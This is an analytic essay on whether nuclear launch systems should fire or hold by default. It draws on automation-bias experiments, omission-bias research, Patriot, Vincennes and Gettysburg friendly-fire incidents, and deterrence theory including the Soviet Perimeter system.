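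Faster operations may use up the time that AI saves. Agahi reports that the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, and that this greatly shortened targeting. Agahi treats the strike on a school in Minab as a warning about acting on such assessments without enough checking, though AI's role in the strike is disputed. This was conventional targeting, where commanders choose their own pace, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear warning. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, so there is little direct evidence for either side.

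Blair estimates that early-warning satellites added about 15 minutes to the warning the United States could expect of a Soviet nuclear missile attack. They also let officers compare two kinds of sensor, which improved safety. But Ford describes how both superpowers used better warning and faster missiles to develop the option of launching before impact, so some of the added time went into making a quick launch possible. New weapons may take away more of that time. Chambers and colleagues expect advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles to be harder to detect in time.

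In a default-to-launch system, the effect of faster analysis would depend on how the designer set the deadline. Suppose AI cuts the time before the briefing from ten minutes to four. If the veto window still closes at minute 20, the leader has 16 minutes to decide instead of ten. If the designer keeps the window at ten minutes, it closes at minute 14, just before the radars could show that no missiles are coming.

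## Whether people use a veto: the experiments

A veto window prevents a mistaken launch only if the officer notices the mistake and objects in time. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from simulated cockpits, drones and control rooms, where researchers can make a machine propose something wrong and watch how the operator responds.

### Consent without noticing

In Olson and Sarter's survey, 206 airline pilots preferred management by consent. They had reason to be wary of their equipment, since 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some time, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, and a later experiment found that management by consent works badly under time pressure.

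In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent instructions, which the automation could act on only if the pilot agreed. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction combined incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately.

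The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were hurried. They did worst when the conflict lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the equipment and the difficulty of predicting what it would do next. A missile officer could make the same mistake by approving a response to an attack without noticing that the computer had added targets in a second country.

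The experiment shows that requiring approval is weak protection if the person approving has not understood the proposal. It had no exception condition, so it cannot show whether the same pilots would have caught more conflicts with a veto.

### Four drones and a 30-second veto

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested management by exception with simulated weapons. Each of their 12 participants supervised four drones that had to destroy 19 targets within set times. Nine were active-duty US Air Force officers or trainees in the reserve officer corps. After at least 90 minutes of training, everyone flew two half-hour missions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

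Three participants used each of four levels of automation:

| Level | What the computer provides | Who arms and fires |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The schedule as a table | The participant |
| Passive | The schedule as a coloured timeline | The participant |
| Active | The timeline, warnings of busy periods and suggested delays | The participant |
| Super active | The timeline and automatic arming and firing | The computer, unless the participant vetoes within a window of up to 30 seconds |

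The super active level is management by exception. Drones at this level spent less time waiting for attention than drones at the other levels, although only the difference from the manual level was clearly significant. On the busier mission, its users scored significantly higher than users of the active level, who wasted time trying to rearrange the whole schedule, but not significantly higher than users of the other two levels. Automatic firing apparently left them more time to watch the map. They had the best grasp of what the drones were currently doing, but were no better at foreseeing what would happen next.

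The drawback was that drones sometimes destroyed targets that headquarters had cancelled. According to the study's summary, management by exception produced more of these "catastrophic events", but the detailed results give this claim little support. There were only eight such errors in the experiment, seven of them on the busier mission. Users of the super active level made more than users of the passive and active levels, but users of the manual level, who had to fire every weapon themselves, made the most. The differences between levels were not close to statistically significant (p = 0.878). If the level of automation had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 88% of the time.

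The three participants under management by exception correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times, and they faced about 15 cancelled targets in total across the two missions. They used the veto box in only five of the 13 cases. In the other eight they took the target off the drone's route, which required more steps. Mitchell and colleagues read this as a sign that these participants understood the problem and were not just clicking on boxes. They attribute the failures to complacency, because participants seemed to treat routes as their own job and firing as the computer's.

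The fairest test of the default compares the passive and super active levels, which had the same timeline. If the participant did nothing, a weapon stayed on the drone under the passive level and fired under the super active level. That comparison uses data from six people. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, management by consent, because they considered it similar to level 6, the veto level.

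Mitchell and colleagues, however, report that an earlier drone study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper found better performance under management by consent than under either manual control or management by exception. Which design makes operators more productive seems to depend on the task and the display.

### When to object

An officer with a veto also has to decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem for a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. They taught the new rules to four working controllers (with nearly 14 years' experience on average), a flight dispatcher and an airline pilot. The group then talked through an incident in front of a static radar picture, with no time limit. In the incident, an aircraft had lost its radio and stopped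 reporting its altitude just after starting to climb, and rush-hour traffic was approaching on a crossing route.

One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once, but others objected that this would overwhelm them and waste airspace. Requiring every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would produce too many messages to follow. Taking over only the nearest aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic mixed together, and a general warning would help little while nobody knew where the silent aircraft was heading. The group agreed on none of these options, and one controller ended by asking, "do we have to do anything?"

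Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify overruling the pilots, and one who waits for evidence has little time left to act. They doubt training can remove the problem. An alarm that signals when to step in does not remove it either, because designers typically set the threshold too early or too late. They also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were unsure how their actions would interfere with the machinery and often let faults grow.

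This was one group of six people discussing an imaginary system, with no comparison group working under consent. It is good evidence that experienced people can find the decision hard even with unlimited time, but it does not measure how often they would get it wrong.

The problem would take a different form in a missile system. A controller's options get worse as two aircraft converge, but a late veto, if it gets through, stops a launch as completely as an early one. An officer would therefore do best to wait for the radars and veto just before the deadline, at the risk of missing it. The difficulty of intervening early carries over more directly, because an officer who vetoes a launch before the radars report has to overrule the satellites without any contrary evidence. Under default-to-hold, an officer with the same doubts can wait, because the person who needs a justification is the one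 who wants to launch.

### Automation bias and slowness

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows a machine's wrong advice. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Neither is the same as a slow response. A slow officer may have judged the alarm correctly and run out of time, while a biased officer may answer at once and be wrong. The difference matters because the default protects against only one of them:

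| Officer's reaction to a false alarm | Default-to-hold | Default-to-launch |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises it and answers in time | No launch | No launch |
| Recognises it but answers too late | No launch | Mistaken launch |
| Believes the machine without adequate checking | Mistaken launch | Mistaken launch |

A longer window helps the slow officer, but it helps the biased officer only if something during the extra minutes prompts a proper check.

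In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied how the bias arises. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students looked after a space capsule's simulated life-support system and had to diagnose its faults. One group worked without help. A second received a diagnosis from a computer, and a third received a diagnosis and a list of repairs. For the fourth group, the computer also carried out the repairs once the student had confirmed the diagnosis, an arrangement called management by consent. All the students with an aid knew it could be wrong, and the experimenters had told them to check it.

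The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then misdiagnosed one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The kind of aid made no significant difference. The wrong diagnosis was followed by 36% of the consent group, compared with 43% and 50% of the other two aided groups.

Of these 18 students, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the error. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the figures disagreed with the computer, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call opening the readings without noticing the error "looking-but-not-seeing".

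A second experiment, with 88 students, tested the explanation. It used only the consent version of the aid and stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had not finished checking. Four had looked at all the necessary readings but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

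Requiring officers to open the radar display before approving a launch would therefore not ensure that they take in what it shows. Asking them to report what the radars show before the system accepts an answer would test their attention better, though it would take some of the time they have to decide.

### How experience changes the bias

In the second experiment, half the students also saw the aid fail once at the start of the session, before the critical error. Only two of these 44 students (4.5%) accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 (20%) who had never seen it fail. The early failure also reduced their trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even after that, they checked more thoroughly, looking at 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group.

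A longer run of correct diagnoses did not clearly increase errors. Among students who had never seen a failure, six of 22 went wrong after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. The groups were small, and a few hours in a laboratory may not reproduce habits formed over a career. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the cadet study described below, found that people make more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An air force that improves its warning system may therefore get fewer false alarms but respond less critically to each one.

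Unlike most of these students, nuclear warning officers who know the history of their field are in the position of someone who has seen the aid fail, because every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. That should encourage them to check warnings, but it could also lead them to dismiss a real one. Launch crews, however, train to act on any valid order, so automation bias may be a greater danger at the execution stage than at the warning stage.

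### A timer that may encourage checking

The most direct evidence on how a veto affects checking comes from a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues, which used essentially the same space-capsule task. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, one computer diagnosed the fault and recommended repairs. Another did the same but also carried out the repairs unless the operator vetoed them. People with the veto spent more time checking the diagnosis and managed better when the automation later broke down.

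Critics of management by exception would predict the opposite, and the timer may explain the result. The veto system waited for a fixed interval whatever the operator did, so operators gained nothing by hurrying. In Manzey and colleagues' consent version, the repair started as soon as the operator confirmed it. Their consent group took about 21 seconds to order a correct repair, compared with 28 seconds for the groups that had to do more of the work themselves. The consent group also skipped more of the checks for the most complicated faults.

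Manzey and colleagues warn that strong practice effects and differences in time pressure make the 2002 result hard to interpret. If the result holds, the benefit comes from the compulsory wait, which a default-to-hold system could also have. Its designers could, for example, set the console to reject any launch approval during the first few minutes, though this would leave less time to launch.

### West Point cadets and the public

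Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared future army officers with civilians. In May 2025 they recruited 236 of the 529 cadets they invited at the US Military Academy at West Point. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 survey of nine countries that used the same experiment.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants were told that the source had been tested extensively, and others that it was still being tested.

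For the main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (automation bias) | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right (counted as aversion) | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The difference in automation bias is statistically significant. The percentages in the table are shares of all rounds analysed, including those with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues estimated that in rounds with wrong advice, cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

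Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when the machine is right. Kahn and colleagues conclude that it was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. Their count of aversion is probably too high. They describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the number they analysed almost exactly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which was about 519 (1,180 easier rounds, with advice given in about 44% of rounds). The 229 cases of "aversion" therefore seem to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Cadets had scored 77% in practice, so there may have been many such rounds.

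This problem affects the finding on automation bias less, because people can be persuaded to drop a right answer only if they gave one first, and the cadets, who were better at the task, probably gave more of them. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had been extensively tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested sources. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later.

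The study is weaker evidence about vetoes than it may seem, because cadets had to change their answers to follow the machine's wrong advice, whereas an officer with a veto lets the machine proceed by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not test errors of omission, so a cadet who resists bad advice when asked for a decision might still fail to interrupt a machine that is acting on its own.

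### Harm through silence

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm through inaction less severely than equal harm through action. It is a bias about blame rather than trust in machines. Kahn and colleagues mention it as one reason people worry more about automation bias than about algorithm aversion, citing among others a 1991 paper by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*.

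In one of Spranca, Minsk and Baron's stories, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. He plans to recommend the dressing so that the opponent will fall ill before their match. In one ending he recommends it. In another, the opponent orders it first, and the player says nothing. His intention and the result are the same in both, yet many participants thought he behaved worse when he recommended the dressing. Those who thought so tended to say that his silence had not caused the illness.

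Applied to weapons, the bias seems to favour whichever outcome the designer chose as the default. Default-to-hold favours restraint, because an officer who wrongly launches causes a catastrophe by acting, while one who wrongly fails to retaliate has only failed to act. Under default-to-launch, the officer has to act to stop the missiles, and a wrong veto might leave the country defenceless. Staying silent during a false alarm would feel less like starting a war than ordering the launch would, because the computer initiated the launch.

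Some of the 1991 results support this inference. Participants' judgements depended on whether the person made a physical movement, whether the harm had another obvious cause, and whether it would have happened in the person's absence. Under default-to-launch, an officer who does not use the veto makes no movement, the computer is another obvious cause, and the missiles would have launched even if the officer had been absent.

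The officer's job weakens the inference. A tennis player has no special duty to protect his opponent's health, but an officer whose only task is to stop mistaken launches has a duty to act, as a lifeguard does. Other people would probably blame that officer severely for staying silent. A Minuteman crew with a valid order has the opposite duty, because leaving the keys unturned would be disobedience. The harms in the story are also equal, whereas an officer who believes that an alarm is false weighs a mistaken nuclear war against the embarrassment of having vetoed a real response. A small bias about blame may have little effect on that choice. It could matter more when the officer thinks the evidence is evenly balanced.

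Neither the MIT drone experiment nor the cadet study tested omission bias in a decision to use weapons. The errors in the drone experiment cannot show whether the bias affects such decisions, because participants who attacked cancelled targets had usually overlooked the cancellation or run out of time, rather than weighed one kind of blame against another. A proper test would give similar officers the same uncertain warning, time limit and stated consequences, and vary only whether the missiles launch if the officer does nothing. It would also need a group that must press a yes key to launch or a no key to hold.

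### From the laboratory to nuclear command

Only a few of these findings concern the default itself. The 2002 space-capsule study suggests that a veto with a fixed wait can increase checking, and the drone experiment suggests that management by exception saves the operator time. Neither reliably shows that people judge a proposed attack better or worse depending on what happens if they do not respond. The assumption that officers judge equally well under both defaults therefore remains unproven, and the evidence does not show which default is likely to produce better judgment if the assumption is wrong.

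The better-supported findings apply to both designs. Pilots consented to actions they had not understood, and students looked at contradictory readings without taking them in. An officer who does the same during a false alarm will let the missiles launch under either design, by pressing yes under default-to-hold or by staying silent under default-to-launch.

The cadets in these studies, who were in their early twenties, are reasonable stand-ins for young launch officers. The airline pilots resemble warning officers, since both are trained professionals who supervise reliable equipment. Cadets and pilots are less like a head of government and advisers who hardly know the procedure, for whom the civilians in the cadet study may be a closer comparison.

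The experiments differ from a nuclear crisis more in the situation than in the people involved. The students met a fault every few minutes and lost nothing if they made a mistake, while a leader may face one serious alarm in a lifetime, with several advisers on the call. Fear might make a leader check more carefully, or it might narrow their attention to a single screen. The error rates of 4%, 20% and 43% therefore cannot be used as estimates for a nuclear crisis. The kinds of mistakes people made are more likely to recur in one, because trained people made them despite knowing that the machine could fail and, in many cases, having evidence of the failure in front of them.

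## Air defence crews with seconds to intervene

In real wars, air defence crews working under both defaults have made the decision that the experiments simulate. The best documented system is Patriot, an American missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

### Patriot's two modes

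In both semi-automatic and automatic modes, Patriot's radar detects an object and its computer classifies it. In semi-automatic mode the system then holds fire unless an operator orders a launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the launch. The operator can also abort the missile in flight, so a veto remains possible for a while after launch. The manufacturer, Raytheon, has described Patriot's human override as "man-in-the-loop", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, although an operator who can only veto is on the loop.

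In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with Army air defence. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against long-range nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated a great deal of risk. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are harder to tell apart. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

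Ballistic missiles changed that. Iraq's shorter-range missiles flew for only three to four minutes and its longer-range ones for six to seven, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). Hawley thinks engaging them is too complex and too fast for a person to direct each step. Crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was confident in it afterwards, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned against this reliance in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the Army's system and training developers. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

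### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the crew. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when they should have been based on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent fit the criteria. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Its IFF equipment had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted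 mode that all coalition aircraft used, so it could not try that mode.

The aircraft's silence therefore counted as evidence that it was hostile, much as a leader's silence counts as evidence of an attack in a dead-hand system. But a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder also gives no reply, so silence alone could not distinguish it from an enemy missile.

Accounts of the time available differ widely. The Ministry of Defence puts the crew's decision time at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army article, gives three minutes from classification to the aircraft's destruction. This last figure includes the interceptor's flight, but that cannot explain the gap between the first two.

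The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would then have saved the aircraft, provided that the battery needed an order to fire. It probably did, because the Ministry of Defence says that the crew decided to engage and launched the missile. However, the published summary does not state the battery's operating mode, and Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic operation. The summary uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was cut off from its battalion. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

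The crew had followed the rules. American investigators found that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry put more weight on the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any missile was fired. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, they added a default-to-hold stage to a default-to-launch system.

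On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he wanted only to prepare. The batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or did not remember, so the first launcher to become ready fired an interceptor. Its seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

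An officer started the engagement with a spoken instruction, but he did not think he was ordering a shot. Before he spoke, the missiles would have stayed on their launchers if nobody acted. Once a launcher was ready, only a veto could have stopped them, and nobody knew that one was needed.

The official summary, which is less detailed, found that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley himself had written in 2007 that the system misclassified the F/A-18, which is not quite the same as reporting a nonexistent missile and then hitting a nearby aircraft. In both versions, the computer showed a ballistic missile where there was none.

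An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. The board believed there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement, but it knew the outcome. The crew thought they were shooting at a ballistic missile, and aborting a shot at a real one could have led to many deaths.

### What the inquiries said about trust

Patriot performed well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged that it had destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged and probably the ninth. But there were also some 41,000 coalition flights, and Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft. That is about one in 20,000 flights, an error rate that might look acceptable in a test. Because real targets were so rare, those two errors were also 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements.

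The Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said its operators were trained to trust the software. It concluded that this approach would work for a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to conditions with many friendly aircraft in the air. It recommended giving operators more control.

More control helps only if the operators can use it. Hawley (2007) quotes an Army board that criticised Patriot crew training for teaching "rote drills" and judged the weapon too deadly for crews with so little preparation. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's review, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley doubts that anyone can stay alert in such conditions and then intervene well. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if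 the rules require human control.

A later test supports him. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software together with a larger command team, meant to give those deciding whether to fire a better picture of the sky. Mistaken shootdowns like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had not reached the required standard in training, so the result is weak evidence of how well the new arrangement would work with a proficient crew, but it does show that adding people to the decision was not enough.

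After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific authorisation from its own controllers, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before authorisation can be obtained, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the rule was never tested against one.

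### The Vincennes: a human order on a false picture

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. Captain Will Rogers had a little under four minutes to judge the threat. He gave the order to fire, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

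The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines its radar, computers and missiles, correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but sailors reported a descent and a military code. Navy investigators believed that stress and expectation had distorted the sailors' reading of the data. This was not automation bias, since reading the data accurately would have helped protect the airliner. A rule that requires a human command before launch can stop a machine's mistake, but a crew that misreads the data can still launch in error.

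The equipment still contributed, because the displays gave altitude as a number and did not show directly whether it was rising or falling, so a hurried operator had to compare readings. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk in this case and in the Patriot shootdowns, though human error also played a part. Human-factors researchers discussed the Vincennes widely, yet Hawley found no mention of it in 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot.

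### The Gettysburg: an order and a late veto

A more recent case involved a human order to fire that a superior could veto. Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected safely, and the second narrowly missed another.

The strike group had spent hours under attack from Houthi drones and cruise missiles. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the ship's system labelled the two jets "unknown". The crew took them for anti-ship missiles. Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026) says the ship's IFF equipment, which should have identified the jets, had failed and needed resetting five times in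 the previous five hours, and that nobody had reported this to superiors. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know it was down.

The captain decided to fire, so at his level the ship was default-to-hold. The strike group above him used "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. The Gettysburg announced that it was engaging and fired its first missile in the same minute. The second followed about 40 seconds later. The battle watch captain, who could have stopped the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An objection in the first half-minute might have prevented the second shot, but there was almost no time to prevent the first.

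Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work and whose commanders can see the battle clearly. The group had known faults in its IFF and data links, so it needed tighter control. The Navy found that the captain's decision "was wrong when measured against the totality of information" available to him. It also blamed his team, which failed to help him regain an accurate picture, and the lack of joint training. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

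The four engagements differ in who or what fired, but a false picture came first in all of them:

| Engagement | What the crew believed it was | What set off the shot | If nobody had acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 1988 | A diving fighter | The captain's order | No shot |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | A crew decision, on the British account | Probably no shot, if the battery needed an order |
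| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Automatic fire, after an order to make launchers ready | No shot while on standby; a shot once ready |
| F/A-18, 2024 | An anti-ship missile | The captain's order, with a veto above him | No shot without the captain; a shot once he had ordered it |

Only one of the four failures clearly involved a system set to fire unless somebody stopped it. This does not show that automatic fire is safer, because these are just a few well-known cases and nobody has published how many engagements each mode handled correctly.

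### When firing by default is reasonable

A ship's last defence is often a radar-guided gun that reaches about 1,500 metres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to judge the target and give an order. If the gun can't fire without that order, the missile will hit the ship. The crew can make the important decision earlier, when they choose whether to switch the gun to automatic.

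The possible losses also favour firing. The MIT slides compare thousands of possible deaths from a missile that gets through with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. With round figures of 1,000 and ten, the earlier loss threshold falls to about 1%, so firing has the lower expected loss even if the target is very probably harmless. But a missile with an ordinary warhead would usually kill far fewer than 1,000 people, and, as the Vincennes case shows, a mistaken shot near a civilian air route can kill far more than ten. Commanders can reduce that danger by keeping friendly and civilian aircraft away from the weapon. In 2003, planners drew up the Tornado's return route without considering where Patriot's missiles could reach.

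Hawley accepts automatic fire for one more situation, a mass attack by ballistic missiles that would overwhelm any operator. Yet Hawley and colleagues wrote in 2005 that letting a computer launch nuclear missiles without human consent would be "totally unacceptable". They offered it as an obvious example and gave no argument, but the conditions that justify the ship's gun explain most of the difference:

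| Condition | A ship's last defence | Nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Seconds | Usually minutes, and longer if some forces can survive the attack |
| Effect of firing | May destroy the incoming weapon | Does not stop warheads already in flight |
| Harm from a mistake | Usually local | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Cost of waiting | The ship may be lost | Some missiles may be lost, and perhaps the ability to order retaliation |
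| Experience | Live trials and combat | Exercises and false alarms |

The second row matters as much as the time limit. A ship's gun that fires at a real missile may save the people on board, but retaliation launched on warning cannot save the cities that the first warheads will hit. It might destroy any weapons the attacker has held back.

The danger of waiting is the condition that comes closest to applying to retaliation as well. If an attack would kill everyone able to order retaliation, a country that waits may lose its chance to retaliate, just as a ship that waits may lose its chance to defend itself. But the value of retaliating after deterrence has failed is much harder to establish than the value of saving a ship.

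## Which state counts as safe: the case for each default

People who design nuclear command systems disagree about what those systems have to prevent, whereas everyone aboard a ship agrees on what its last defence has to prevent. The word "fail-safe" can hide this disagreement. Fail-safe equipment goes into a safe state when it breaks, so somebody must decide beforehand which state that is. The answer depends on what the equipment is for. When the power fails, the electric lock on a fire exit should release so that people can get out, while the lock on a bank vault should stay shut.

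A missile engineer will usually say that the safe state is no launch. A deterrence planner may reply that a country is unsafe if its enemies can see that it could not retaliate, because they may then attack. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2013) suggested that Russian leaders saw themselves in this position, believing they were "dangerously, provocatively vulnerable" because they could not count on commanding their forces after an attack.

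Such a planner wants a fail-deadly force, in which losing commanders or communication links does not prevent retaliation and may trigger it. Default-to-launch is the extreme form. Transfer on silence is also fail-deadly. Although silence alone does not trigger a launch, a British submarine can still retaliate after an attack has destroyed London.

The engineer and the planner are also thinking about different periods. The engineer is concerned with the minutes after an alarm, when the worst thing the equipment can do is launch by mistake, while the planner is concerned with the years before any alarm, when an enemy may be deciding whether an attack would be worthwhile.

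### Retaliation without a leader

The simplest argument for a fail-deadly force is that it deters a decapitation strike. If only the president can order retaliation, an enemy might hope to prevent it by killing the president and a few successors, without having to find hundreds of missiles. That plan would fail if the leaders' deaths passed the decision to officers elsewhere or triggered a launch.

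Credibility is a separate problem, because a leader who survives may still decide not to retaliate. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling proposes giving up the choice in advance. An army with a bridge behind it can retreat, and its enemy may keep advancing in the hope that it will. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to decide whether to attack an opponent that cannot retreat.

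Schelling borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law. Before a collision there may be a period when only one of the two parties can still prevent it, and the law holds that party responsible. Schelling argues that in strategy the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the last clear chance to its opponent. A default-to-launch system could do this, because once a leader has switched it on and announced what will trigger it, the enemy can avoid war only by not attacking.

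Leaders have claimed to be in this position without any machine. In 1959 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman against using force over Berlin. "Our rockets will fly automatically," he said, and his colleagues repeated "automatically." The French general Pierre Gallois admired the performance. Schelling thought that the United States, which was spending $50 billion a year on defence, should not have to rely on a similar ritual. He also reports that some French commentators wanted to put their country's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control to make its threats more believable.

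### The claim that Perimeter restrained Soviet leaders

Soviet designers said they built the Perimeter doomsday system to make nuclear war less likely to start by mistake. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) bases this account on interviews with Valery Yarynich, one of the system's designers, and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners assumed that a strike would land 10 to 15 minutes after their radars detected it. A leader who expected to die in that time and lose any chance of retaliating had a strong reason to launch on the radar's evidence alone.

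With Perimeter, that leader could instead switch the system on and wait. If the warning was a false alarm, such as radar detecting a flock of geese, there would be no explosions and the system would stand down. Retaliation would follow without further action from him if the attack was real. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

The logic is sound, within limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls launch on warning the riskiest option because a small error or malfunction could set off a catastrophe. Explosions on a country's own soil are much harder to mistake, so anything that persuades a frightened leader to wait for them rules out a large class of false alarms.

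It is less certain that Perimeter ever had this effect. The claim comes from people associated with the system, speaking more than 20 years later, and no public account describes a crisis in which a Soviet leader switched it on instead of launching. If Gennady Khromov was right that nobody could order retaliation before the first explosion, Soviet leaders were already supposed to wait, so Perimeter may have added little restraint. It may have made the existing rule easier to accept, though, because waiting no longer risked losing the ability to retaliate.

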